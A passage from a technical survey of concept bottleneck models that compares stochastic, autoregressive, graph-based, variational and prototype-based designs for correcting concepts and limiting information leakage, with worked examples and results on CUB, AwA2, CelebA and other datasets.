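Correlations between concepts can also be useful. In an ordinary CBM, correcting one concept leaves the predictions for all the others unchanged, even those that are probably wrong for the same reason. On CUB, Koh and colleagues had to correct several groups of attributes before label accuracy rose much. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which correcting one concept also updates the predictions for related concepts.

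For each image, the encoder of a stochastic CBM predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept logits:

$$\eta \mid x \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)\big).$$

The mean $\mu(x)$ contains one logit per concept, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma(x)$ describes how the logits vary together. The model samples logits from this distribution, converts them to probabilities and draws a 0 or 1 for each concept. The label predictor receives only these binary values, and the model averages the predictor's outputs over many samples. A penalty on the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$ discourages unnecessary links between concepts.

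Vandenhirtz and colleagues illustrate an intervention with a yellow warbler whose main colour the model has got wrong. With invented numbers, it works as follows:

1. The model predicts a mean logit of $-1$ for "primary colour yellow" and $-0.5$ for "yellow crown", which correspond to probabilities of 27 and 38 per cent. Both logits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8.
2. A person states that the primary colour is yellow. The model now needs a logit to represent this. It considers the values inside the 99 per cent confidence region around its own prediction and chooses the one that makes "yellow" most probable. For a single concept, this is 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, so the new logit is $-1 + 2.58 = 1.58$.
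3. The model updates the other concepts with the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution. If $S$ is the set of corrected concepts and $R$ the rest, the new mean is
$$\bar\mu_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S).$$
The mean for "yellow crown" becomes $-0.5 + 0.8 \times 2.58 = 1.56$, or a probability of 83 per cent. Its variance falls from 1 to 0.36.
4. The label predictor receives exactly 1 for the primary colour, and values for the crown drawn from the updated distribution.

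The confidence region replaces the rule of setting a corrected logit to its 5th or 95th percentile in the training data. Under that rule, a logit of 3 for "primary colour yellow" might fall to 2.5 when a person confirmed the colour, and the update would then lower the predicted probability of a yellow crown. The confidence region prevents this and limits how far one correction can move the other concepts.

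This design keeps the hard values at 0 and 1 and stores the correlation in $\Sigma$. A corrected "black head" therefore has the same value in every image, whereas the "present" vector of a CEM can still vary between images. For uncorrected predictions, however, the encoder can still use the rest of the image to decide between 0 and 1.

On CUB, the stochastic CBM had a label accuracy of 69.9 per cent before any intervention, compared with 67.7 for a hard CBM and 69.6 for a CEM. Its main advantage was that its accuracy rose faster than that of the other models when concepts were corrected, especially over the first few corrections. This held on a synthetic dataset, CUB and the image dataset CIFAR-10. The comparison puts the CEM at a disadvantage, since Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained it without the random interventions that its designers recommend. They did this so that none of the models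 would be trained for interventions.

A version with one covariance matrix for all images lets people see the correlations among all 112 CUB concepts at once, but it was less accurate than the version with a matrix for each image. It responded slightly better to interventions on the synthetic data, where the true covariance was fixed, but not on the other datasets. In both versions, the number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of concepts, and CUB requires 6,328 distinct entries.

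Modelling the dependence between concepts does not make up for missing ones. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several models with complete and shortened concept lists, and their CEM did receive random interventions during training:

| Label accuracy (%) | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
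|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic CBM | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| CEM | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic CBM | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

With the short concept lists, the stochastic CBM was barely better than the hard CBM. The residual version adds 20 variables without concept labels to the same joint distribution, so correcting a concept can also update them. These variables restored the accuracy, and with 22 CUB concepts the model also did better than the CEM when people corrected only a few of them.

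A model with extra, unnamed variables may come to rely on them more than on its concepts. Marcou and colleagues therefore add a loss that trains the model to predict the right label when all concepts are set to their true values. Without this loss, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy of a model with 500 extra variables.

### Autoregressive models and concept graphs

An earlier model, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), predicts the concepts one after another. Each prediction depends on the image and on all the concepts before it:

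$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(c_i \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

This autoregressive CBM uses a separate small network for each concept, so it can learn more complicated dependencies than the linear ones a normal distribution captures. For example, it could learn that a striped wing makes a striped tail likely only if the back is also striped.

Predicting concepts in sequence makes the autoregressive model slow. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that its test time on CUB was 15 times that of the other models. Corrections to a concept late in the order are also harder to process, because the model has to revise the earlier concepts by sampling many complete sets of concept values and giving more weight to those that fit the correction. In Vandenhirtz and colleagues' experiments, the autoregressive model gained more from interventions than a hard CBM, but it caught up with the stochastic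 CBM only when nearly all the concepts were corrected.

Designers who already know how the concepts are related can specify the links themselves. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents CREAM, a model built around a graph of permitted connections. For Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the graph links "clothes" to "tops", and "tops" to the classes T-shirt, pullover and shirt. Each concept has its own block of hidden values, and its score can depend only on that block and those of its parents in the graph. A second set of links determines which concepts can affect the prediction of each class.

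Kalampalikis and colleagues show that the same scheme covers the other models. A graph without links between concepts gives an ordinary CBM, one in which every concept depends on all earlier ones gives an autoregressive CBM, and one with links in both directions corresponds to a stochastic CBM. CREAM can also treat concepts as mutually exclusive by making their probabilities sum to 1. A covariance matrix can make two tail colours unlikely to occur together but cannot rule the combination out.

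An experiment with eight clothing concepts shows which part of the design prevents leakage. These concepts do not distinguish all the classes, so a predictor that receives their true values is right only 60 per cent of the time. An ordinary CBM reached 91.2 per cent, which means that its concept scores must have carried extra information. The results for CREAM without its optional side channel, a path for information outside the concepts, were:

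| Restrictions in CREAM | Label accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Links between concepts only | 90.3 |
| Links between concepts, with exclusive groups | 67.6 |
| Links from concepts to classes only | 57.3 |
| Both kinds of link, with exclusive groups | 57.1 |

Links between concepts barely reduced the leakage by themselves. Adding exclusive groups, which also specify how concepts relate, cut the excess over 60 per cent by about three quarters. Limiting which concepts each class could use eliminated the excess, at least by this measure. Modelling the dependence between concepts can therefore reduce leakage, but it does not guarantee pure concept scores.

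CREAM computes every block from features of the whole image, so the block for "black back" can still encode the head colour even if the graph leaves out the link between "black head" and "black back". In the clothing model, Kalampalikis and colleagues found that the blocks of different concepts were largely uncorrelated unless the graph connected them. This is encouraging, but as the whitening example shows, uncorrelated blocks can still depend on each other in other ways.

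On CUB, CREAM with its side channel had a label accuracy of 72.9 per cent, compared with 70.6 for the stochastic CBM and 67.0 for the autoregressive CBM. Its concept accuracy was lower than theirs, at 86.8 per cent compared with 90.3 and 94.2 respectively. It took about 2.5 times as long to train as an ordinary CBM, while the stochastic model took 9 times as long and the autoregressive model 14 times.

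Vandenhirtz and colleagues, by contrast, found that all their models took the same time to train. The results probably differ because Kalampalikis and colleagues kept the image network fixed, so the concept layers accounted for more of the total time.

CREAM's main drawback is that designers need to know which links belong in its graph. They can leave uncertain parts of the graph fully connected or let an algorithm propose the links, but a wrong graph blocks information that the model needs.

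### When the correlations change

The correlations that all these models learn may not hold in new data. Suppose a stochastic CBM is trained on a flock in which 80 per cent of black-headed birds have black backs. In a new flock, the two colours are unrelated and half the birds have black backs. If a branch hides a bird's back and a person corrects the head to "black", the model assigns a probability of about 80 per cent to a black back, when it should be 50 per cent. If the correlation were reversed in the new flock, most of these updates would be wrong.

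The damage depends on how uncertain the model is about the second concept. For a single correction with the 99 per cent confidence region, the formula in step 3 reduces to a change of $2.58\,\rho\,\sigma$ in the second concept's logit, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two concepts' logits and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the second. If $\rho = 0.8$ and the back is hidden, with $\sigma = 1$, its logit moves by 2.06. If the back is clearly visible, with $\sigma = 0.2$, the logit moves by 0.41, which would rarely change the answer.

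This protection requires a covariance matrix for each image, because a single matrix for all images assigns the same $\sigma$ to hidden and visible backs. It also requires accurate uncertainty estimates, which networks may fail to produce on unfamiliar images.

The dependence is also easy to switch off because people can edit the covariance matrix, as Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out. If they set all the off-diagonal entries to zero, a correction affects only the concept it is about, as in a hard CBM. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also describes the explicit record of dependencies as a special advantage of the design. Removing the entries does not remove all dependence, since the encoder may have learned to predict the back from the head when it computes the means, but an ordinary CBM has the same weakness.

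Such shifts can also affect methods that remove dependence, as in the example of the flock's independent back score, and these methods have no matrix for a person to edit.

Direct evidence on the objection is limited, because Vandenhirtz and colleagues and Marcou and colleagues tested their models on images from the same datasets they trained on. Even on these images, spreading corrections sometimes made predictions worse. On AwA2, Marcou and colleagues found that the first few corrections slightly lowered the average AUC of the concept predictions for the stochastic CBM with the full concept list and for the residual version with both lists, though the AUC recovered as they corrected more concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues also saw the stochastic CBM's label accuracy on CUB fall after certain interventions, but the same happened to an ordinary CBM, which does not spread corrections. A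 more direct test would reverse a correlation after training and compare the same model with and without the off-diagonal entries.

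## Methods that hold each concept's embedding steady across inputs

A model can keep its representations of correlated concepts pure without decorrelating the concepts, as long as each representation depends only on its own concept's value. Most of the methods below aim for this by pulling a concept's representation towards a fixed value. They differ in how strongly they pull and in what they do with the other information in the image.

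In the earlier CEM example, the "present" vector for "black head" was $(2,1)$ for a bird over water and $(1,2)$ for a bird in a forest. A fully consistent model would use one vector for both, such as their mean, $(1.5, 1.5)$.

### Concept Mixup in RECEM

Cai and colleagues built the Reliability-Enhanced Concept Embedding Model (RECEM) as an alternative to methods that aim to push different concepts apart, such as the concept orthogonal loss. They argue that these methods assume concepts are independent, but real concepts are often correlated. RECEM is designed to give a concept the same meaning in every image where it appears, whatever else the image contains.

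It does this partly through Concept Mixup, an extra step in the training of a CEM:

1. For each concept, average the "present" vectors of all the images that have it. Call this average $\bar v$.
2. In each of those images, replace the concept's vector with a blend of the average and the image's own "present" vector $v$, namely $\beta\,\bar v + (1-\beta)\,v$. Absent concepts keep their usual mixture.
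3. Predict the label from the blended vectors and add the error to the training loss, with a weight $\lambda_m$ of 0.1.

The blending weight $\beta$ starts at 0 and rises during training. With $\beta = 0.5$, the two birds' vectors become $(1.75, 1.25)$ and $(1.25, 1.75)$. A label predictor that subtracts the second entry from the first gets $0.5$ and $-0.5$, compared with $1$ and $-1$ from the original vectors. With $\beta = 1$, it gets zero for both birds and can distinguish the species only by their other concepts.

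Concept Mixup makes variation less useful to the label predictor but does not penalise it. If the encoder doubled each bird's distance from the mean, giving $(2.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2.5)$, blending with $\beta = 0.5$ would restore the original $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The "absent" vectors can also still vary, which matters on CUB because any one bird lacks most of the listed colours and shapes.

### Separating concepts from the rest of the image

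RECEM's other mechanism serves disentanglement in the sense of separation from nuisance. A linear layer reads the image code $h$ and outputs a vector $\hat z$, which should hold whatever the concepts do not describe. Three terms in the loss shape this vector:

- **Gradient reversal.** A classifier tries to predict the species from $\hat z$. The layer between them passes values forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the training signal on its way back. The classifier therefore learns to find the species in $\hat z$, while the encoder learns to hide it.
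- **HSIC.** This term penalises statistical dependence between $\hat z$ and the concept vectors. Its weight is the same $\beta$ that controls the blending.
- **Reconstruction.** A linear decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from the concept vectors and $\hat z$ together. Without this term, the encoder could satisfy the other two by outputting the same $\hat z$ for every image.

Together, these terms push information about the species into the concept vectors. The decoder needs this information because $h$ contains it, and gradient reversal keeps it out of $\hat z$. Cai and colleagues intend this, since they want the concept vectors to hold signals that help classification. But the species is part of a concept's context, so this pressure works against Concept Mixup. The same happens to a background that predicts the species. If gulls nearly always appear over water, $\hat z$ cannot encode the water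 without revealing the species. The mechanism is therefore best suited to nuisances unrelated to the label.

The HSIC term has a similar problem. Cai and colleagues reject independence between concepts because concepts are correlated, but they use this term to make the concepts independent of everything else in the image, which can also be correlated with them. A penalty that compared only images with the same concept values would avoid this.

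### What RECEM achieves

Cai and colleagues trained RECEM and a CEM with the same settings and averaged the results over five runs. The concept alignment score (CAS) measures how well clusters of a concept's vectors match its labels. A lower oracle impurity score (OIS) is better.

| | CEM | RECEM |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy (%), CUB | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Label accuracy (%), CelebA with 64 classes | 41.7 | 50.1 |
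| Label accuracy (%), AwA2 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Label accuracy (%), CUB with random new backgrounds | 60.2 | 64.1 |
| CAS, CUB | 86.1 | 93.2 |
| CAS, CelebA | 79.5 | 84.4 |
| OIS, CUB | 43.5 | 56.5 |
| OIS, CelebA | 41.0 | 28.0 |

The background test provides the clearest evidence for the method because it changes only the scene behind each bird. Accuracy fell by 18.8 points for the CEM and 15.7 points for RECEM, so RECEM's drop was about a sixth smaller. RECEM's vectors also changed less than the CEM's.

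The largest gain in accuracy, on CelebA, is less informative than its size suggests. In this version of the dataset, the six labelled attributes define the class, so a model loses nothing by ignoring context. A face also counts as correct only if the model effectively gets all six attributes right, so a small improvement in concept accuracy produces a larger one in class accuracy. RECEM raised concept accuracy from 87.2 to 88.6 per cent. If errors on different attributes were independent, that alone would raise the share of faces with all six attributes correct from 44 to 48 per cent, about half of the gain in class accuracy.

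On CUB, the improvement in label accuracy is within the reported uncertainty. The CAS rose clearly, but on this dataset information about the species can also raise the score. The OIS got worse, which Cai and colleagues attribute to CUB's correlated concepts because the score assumes independence. However, the OIS compares the learned concepts with the true labels, which include those correlations, and both models used the same images. The OIS may instead have worsened because RECEM's vectors carry more information about other concepts, as the reconstruction and gradient reversal terms would encourage, or because they carry less than the true labels do, which the OIS also counts as impurity.

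The CelebA comparison of CAS also calls for caution, because the two models' scores may not come from the same task. The CEM's score matches, to one decimal place, the one its designers published for the incomplete version of the task.

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of RECEM to see which ones mattered. In this table, "separation" means the gradient reversal and HSIC terms together:

| Parts added to a CEM | CUB accuracy (%) | CelebA accuracy (%) |
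|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 41.7 |
| Mixup | 79.5 | 46.7 |
| Separation | 78.9 | 43.5 |
| Reconstruction | 79.2 | 45.3 |
| Mixup and separation | 79.5 | 46.9 |
| Mixup and reconstruction | 79.6 | 46.8 |
| Separation and reconstruction | 79.2 | 45.3 |
| All three | 79.8 | 50.1 |

Mixup is the most useful part on both datasets. Reconstruction alone improved CelebA accuracy by 3.6 points, although it does not separate concepts from nuisance factors. Adding the separation terms to reconstruction made no difference until mixup was also present. These experiments used ordinary images, so they did not test which part makes the model more robust to new backgrounds.

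Pulling embeddings too strongly towards the mean reduces accuracy. When Cai and colleagues raised the weight of the mixup loss from 0.1 to 1, accuracy fell from 79.8 to 78.3 per cent on CUB and from 91.4 to 89.9 per cent on AwA2, both below the plain CEM. On CelebA it fell from 50.1 to 48.8 per cent but stayed well above the CEM, as one would expect when the concepts determine the label. As they increased $\beta$, validation accuracy rose and then dipped slightly. $\beta$ controls both the HSIC term and the blending, so it is unclear which caused the dip.

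When people corrected concepts, RECEM improved faster than the other models, including on the incomplete version of CelebA. With most concepts corrected, it reached nearly 100 per cent on CUB and on the complete CelebA task. These results come from a single preprint, and the OIS is its only measure of what one concept's vector reveals about the others.

### A fixed centre for each concept value

V-CEM, the variational concept embedding model of De Santis and colleagues, penalises variation directly. It assumes that a concept's embedding depends only on the concept's value and random noise, so the image matters only for working out that value. For each concept, the model learns two centres, $\mu^+$ for "present" and $\mu^-$ for "absent". The target distribution for the embedding of a present concept, called the prior, is a normal distribution around $\mu^+$ with a variance of 1 in each entry.

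The encoder still reads the image. For each image and concept, it outputs a mean $\hat\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_z^2(x)$ for each of the $m$ entries, and in training the label predictor receives a vector drawn at random from that distribution. The loss includes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the image's distribution departs from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac12\left[\lVert \hat\mu(x) - \mu \rVert^2 + \sum_{z=1}^{m}\sigma_z^2(x) - m - \sum_{z=1}^{m}\ln \sigma_z^2(x)\right].$$

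Here $\mu$ is $\mu^+$ or $\mu^-$, depending on the concept's value. The divergence is zero only when the image's distribution equals the prior. If the two were equal for every image, all black-headed birds would share one distribution of vectors, and the representation would be exactly consistent.

Suppose the centre for "black head" is $(1.5, 1.5)$, and the encoder outputs a mean of $(2,1)$ for the bird over water, with variances of 1. The KL term is then

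$$\tfrac12\,[\,0.25 + 0.25 + 2 - 2 - 0\,] = 0.25.$$

The bird in the forest, with a mean of $(1,2)$, has the same value. The noise makes the two birds' distributions overlap, so someone who knew both distributions and saw a single vector could name the right bird only 76 per cent of the time. If the encoder reduced the variances to 0.25, that figure would rise to 92 per cent, but the KL term would rise to 0.89. The penalty grows both when a bird's mean moves away from the prior's centre and when its variance falls below the prior's.

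De Santis and colleagues minimise the sum

$$\mathcal L = \tfrac1k \mathcal L_C + \lambda_t \mathcal L_Y + \lambda_p\,\mathrm{KL},$$

with $\lambda_t = 0.1$ and $\lambda_p = 0.05$, where the KL term adds up the divergences of all the concepts. At $\lambda_p = 0$, nothing keeps the embeddings near their centres, and the model behaves like a CEM. As $\lambda_p$ grows, each embedding depends less on the image and more on the concept's value, so the model approaches a CBM.

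When a person intervenes to confirm a black head, V-CEM replaces the entire concept vector with $\mu^+$, so both birds receive $(1.5, 1.5)$. A CEM would give them $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$.

By aiming for consistency, V-CEM promotes both purity and separation from nuisance factors. Its KL term compares each embedding with a prior for that concept's own value, so the embeddings have to be independent only once the concept values are known. This is possible even when the concepts are correlated, although De Santis and colleagues describe the concepts as independent and list that as a limitation. Unlike a stochastic CBM, V-CEM has no way for one correction to update related concepts.

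### Accuracy and cohesion in V-CEM

De Santis and colleagues tested V-CEM on images and text. Two tasks use handwritten digits as concepts, and the model predicts whether a digit is even or what two digits add up to. The text datasets are CEBaB, which contains restaurant reviews, and IMDB, which contains film reviews. In their version of CelebA, the model uses seven attributes as concepts to predict three others, so the concept list is incomplete. CRC, the cohesiveness score, is higher when the "present" and "absent" embeddings form tight, well-separated groups. The CBM in the table has a two-layer label predictor.

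| | Accuracy (%): CBM | CEM | V-CEM | CRC: CBM | CEM | V-CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Digit sum | 68.6 | 69.8 | 73.1 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| CelebA | 51.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| CEBaB | 72.5 | 80.1 | 79.6 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| IMDB | 86.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

V-CEM matched or exceeded the CEM's accuracy on four tasks, and on CEBaB it fell short by no more than the variation between runs. Its embeddings were more cohesive than the CEM's on all five. Cohesion improved least on CelebA, where embeddings also raised accuracy most, by 13.5 points over the CBM. V-CEM probably kept its accuracy there by letting the embeddings continue to vary with the face.

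V-CEM's main benefit appeared when De Santis and colleagues added random noise to the inputs and then corrected wrong concepts. The CEM hardly improved, because its corrected vectors still came from the noisy input. V-CEM improved about as much as the CBMs, and more than a probabilistic CBM on every dataset except IMDB. On inputs without noise, corrections made little difference on most tasks, partly because the models already predicted the concepts well.

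As expected, raising $\lambda_p$ made corrections more effective under noise but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the team chose 0.05 as a compromise. They tested no other kind of shift, such as a changed background. V-CEM has no mechanism to detect unusual inputs.

### Predicting the representation from the concept

The minimal CBM, from *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, applies nearly the same penalty to a model without concept embeddings. An ordinary CBM has to predict the concept from its representation. A minimal CBM also has to predict the representation from the concept, which is possible only if the representation contains little else. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is a fixed number, $3$ for "present" and $-3$ for "absent", and the model adds noise with a variance of 1. The KL term then reduces to a squared distance:

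$$\tfrac12\,(f(x) - 3)^2 \quad\text{for a present concept.}$$

For a black head, an output of 2 incurs a penalty of 0.5 and an output of 3 incurs none. The penalty, weighted by $\gamma$, minimises $I(\hat c_i; x \mid c_i)$, the information about the image that remains in the representation once the concept is known. The image includes all of the concept's context, so reducing this quantity to zero guarantees consistency. Purity and separation from nuisance follow, as in V-CEM.

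To test for separation from nuisance directly, the paper withholds some labelled properties from training and checks whether they can be recovered. One classifier predicts a withheld property from the true concepts, and another also sees the learned representations. The amount of uncertainty that the second classifier removes, as a share of the property's entropy, measures the leak. On CUB, for example, the models learned 12 groups of attributes, and the other 15 served as nuisances. Each cell gives the leak first and the label accuracy second, both in per cent:

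| Leak / accuracy | CBM | CEM | Minimal CBM, low $\gamma$ | Medium $\gamma$ | High $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 / 99.9 | 43.2 / 100.0 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| 3dshapes | 18.1 / 100.0 | 15.8 / 100.0 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.9 / 77.5 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
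| AwA2 | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.1 / 90.7 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.9 / 90.1 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

In MPI3D and 3dshapes, two datasets with controlled properties, the label is the object's shape, which is not one of the concepts. A consistent model therefore has almost nothing from which to predict the label, and accuracy falls sharply as $\gamma$ rises. On 3dshapes at low $\gamma$, leakage is low and accuracy is perfect, but leakage there is measured on the colours of the floor and wall. The model could discard most of that information while its representations still encoded the shape.

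On CUB, where the concepts are more informative about the label, medium $\gamma$ reduced the leak by about a quarter with almost no loss of label accuracy, although the uncertainty in the leak is large. High $\gamma$ lowered label accuracy by four points. Concept accuracy barely changed, falling from 96.3 per cent for the CBM to 95.8 per cent for the minimal CBM with high $\gamma$. On CIFAR-10, even a strong penalty removed very little of the leak. The paper suggests that complete removal is harder for varied images and depends on the capacity of the image network.

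Nuisances unrelated to the label were much easier to remove. In 3dshapes, the CEM retained 41 per cent of the information about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task, while the minimal CBM retained none, even at low $\gamma$.

The penalty also lowered the OIS, and models with a lower OIS generally leaked less. The OIS could therefore help a designer choose $\gamma$, since measuring the leak itself requires labels for the nuisances. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, minimal CBMs with low or medium $\gamma$ gained the most from interventions when people corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where all the models leaked little, there was hardly any difference.

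### A variable part that the model can drop

A minimal CBM discards information that would help on ordinary images. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that keeps this information but reduces its influence when the input looks unusual. The paper reports that a CEM was much less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones, even with every concept corrected. The corrections selected vectors that still came from the noisy image, an effect the paper calls leakage poisoning. An ordinary CBM that represents concepts as probabilities recovers fully in the same test, because each correction sets a value that does not depend on the image.

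Their model, MixCEM, splits each of the CEM's vectors into a fixed part and a residual that depends on the image:

$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

The vectors $\bar c_i^+$ and $\bar c_i^-$ are the same for all images. The entropy of the concept score in bits, $H(p_i)$, is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the score is 0.5, so an uncertain score shrinks the residual.

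For the bird over water, let the fixed "present" vector be $(1.5, 1.5)$ and the residual $(0.5, -0.5)$. If the model scores "black head" at 0.99, it keeps 92 per cent of the residual, giving $(1.96, 1.04)$. At 0.8 it keeps 28 per cent, giving $(1.64, 1.36)$. At 0.5 only the fixed vector remains. If a person then confirms the black head, the model uses only this "present" vector, and the residual stays reduced.

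Several other features make the fixed part useful on its own:

- An extra loss, the prior error, measures how well the label predictor does with the fixed vectors and the true concept values alone.
- During training, the model drops residuals at random, so the label predictor learns to work without them. At test time, it averages its predictions over 50 such random selections.
- After training, a calibration step adjusts the concept scores on held-out images so that they better reflect the model's uncertainty.

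MixCEM helps separate concept embeddings from nuisance variation only when that variation makes the concept predictions uncertain. On clear images, the residual passes through almost unchanged, so two black-headed birds can still have different vectors for "black head". Changing the background could also change the vector, if the head stays easy to recognise. This goal is weaker than V-CEM's, which discourages variation in every image.

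The weaker goal costs little accuracy. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' experiments, MixCEM came within about 1.5 points of the CEM on all six tasks, including those with shortened concept lists:

| Label accuracy (%) | CBM with probabilities | CEM | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 71.0 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| CUB, 22 concepts | 56.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 87.5 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
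| AwA2, 9 concepts | 76.3 | 90.1 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 78.6 |
| CelebA, 6 of 8 attributes | 24.2 | 34.9 | 35.6 |

The differences were much larger when concepts were corrected on altered images. When random black and white specks corrupted up to 10 per cent of the image values, MixCEM's advantage over the CEM reached about 48 per cent, on AwA2 with nine concepts. On images shrunk to a quarter of their size, it led by up to 20 percentage points with all concepts corrected. It also did better on blurred and rotated images, and on photographs of house numbers after training on handwritten digits.

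Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also compared each model with a predictor that uses only the corrected concepts. If a model is less accurate than this predictor, the image information is making its predictions worse. On noisy images, MixCEM was usually at least as accurate as the predictor, with exceptions on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, where the concept labels are less reliable. The other models designed for incomplete concept lists were usually less accurate than the predictor.

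Changes in background were harder to handle. On TravelingBirds with the full concept list, three simpler models, including an ordinary CBM, were more accurate than MixCEM before any corrections once species and background were no longer linked. One of them, the probabilistic CBM, represents concepts with vectors that are the same for every image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed vectors make a model less likely to learn the background shortcut. With a shortened concept list, MixCEM was the most accurate both before and after corrections.

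In MixCEM's ablations, the prior error appears to be an important component. Interventions worked less well on both clean and noisy images when its weight was low, and worked well even without a concept loss when its weight was near 1. Random dropping made little difference on CUB but helped on CelebA, and calibration helped on some of the noisy tasks. These experiments do not isolate the entropy factor, so its contribution is unclear. MixCEM also relies on a person who can recognise the concepts, and an image too distorted for an expert to read may still poison the prediction.

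### Tying concepts to example pictures

A fixed vector can still represent the wrong feature, such as a "black tail" vector that responds to heads. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, address this by linking concepts to pictures that a person can inspect. Their model predicts concepts in three steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair in a photograph of a face, and masks everything else.
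2. The model compares each part with a set of learned prototypes. Each prototype consists of a small picture and a list of concept probabilities.
3. The part takes its concepts from the prototypes it most resembles. The model rounds them to 0 or 1 and passes them to the label predictor.

The table of prototypes is the same for every input, so it works as a visual dictionary in which "brown hair" means resembling one of the pictures listed under that concept. To keep the pictures faithful, the model computes each prototype's internal vector from its picture. Halfway through training, it also replaces every prototype with the closest real image part.

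The masks help separate concepts from nuisance factors, since hidden pixels cannot affect the concepts predicted from a part. The rounded values also keep finer differences between images from reaching the label predictor. However, the prototypes do not separate concepts from one another. One picture may represent both "bangs" and "blond hair", and correcting one concept can rule out prototypes, which can change the prediction for the other. Such linked corrections improved concept accuracy on CUB, where concepts are strongly correlated, but worked less well than ordinary corrections on CelebA.

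The model's label accuracy was 63.4 per cent on CUB, compared with 63.6 for an ordinary CBM, and 83.0 per cent on a CelebA task, compared with 84.0 for the CBM. A person can also repair the model's dictionary. Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on coloured digits with deliberately wrong concept labels, then corrected the prototypes whose labels did not match their pictures. Concept accuracy on clean test data rose from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent.

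Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives people more pictures to check. On CUB, Colamonaco and colleagues skipped the segmentation and treated each photograph as a single part. Those prototypes show whole birds with their backgrounds, so a person cannot tell from them whether the model's prediction of "black head" depends on the head.

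## Whether high accuracy needs embeddings that vary with the input

Minimal CBMs lost most of their accuracy on MPI3D, where the label was the object's shape and none of the concepts described it. No training method could have avoided this. If the concept representations together depend on the image only through the true concept values, they contain no more information about the label than those values do, so an incomplete concept list limits the model's accuracy.

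### How an incomplete list limits accuracy

Let $C$ stand for all the true concept values and $\hat C$ for all the representations together. If $\hat C$ depends on the image $X$ only through $C$, then $I(\hat C; X \mid C) = 0$. The encoder has no access to the label $Y$ except through the image, so

$$I(Y;\hat C) \le I(Y;C) + I(Y;\hat C\mid C) \le I(Y;C) + I(X;\hat C \mid C) = I(Y;C).$$

A network without random noise meets this condition whenever all its concepts are consistent, because each concept then has one vector for "present" and one for "absent". The model gives up whatever the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts:

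$$I(Y;X\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid X, C).$$

A concept list is complete when this gap is zero. Espinosa Zarlenga's example of an incomplete list is one that lacks "scales" in a task that involves recognising reptiles.

Suppose a collection holds 40 lizards, 40 salamanders and 20 frogs, and the only concept is "tail". An animal without a tail is a frog, so it is not a reptile. Half of the 80 animals with tails are reptiles, which leaves one bit of uncertainty for each. The gap is $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ bits. The best rule based on the tail is right for all 20 frogs and half of the other animals, which gives an accuracy of 60 per cent. Adding the concept "scales" raises this to 100 per cent. In general, the highest accuracy that true concepts allow is $\sum_c P(c)\max_y P(y\mid c)$.

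A jointly trained CBM can exceed 60 per cent accuracy without the extra concept if it leaks class information through its concept scores, for example by giving lizards a slightly higher "tail" score than salamanders.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this kind of leakage as $H(y\mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$, the same quantity that Makonnen and colleagues estimate. It cannot exceed the gap $I(Y;X\mid C)$, because the representations are computed from the image. If the concept list is complete, this gap is zero, so leakage in this sense cannot occur.

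Parisini and colleagues estimated the limit for several datasets by training label predictors on the true concept values, first with the full list and then with some concepts removed:

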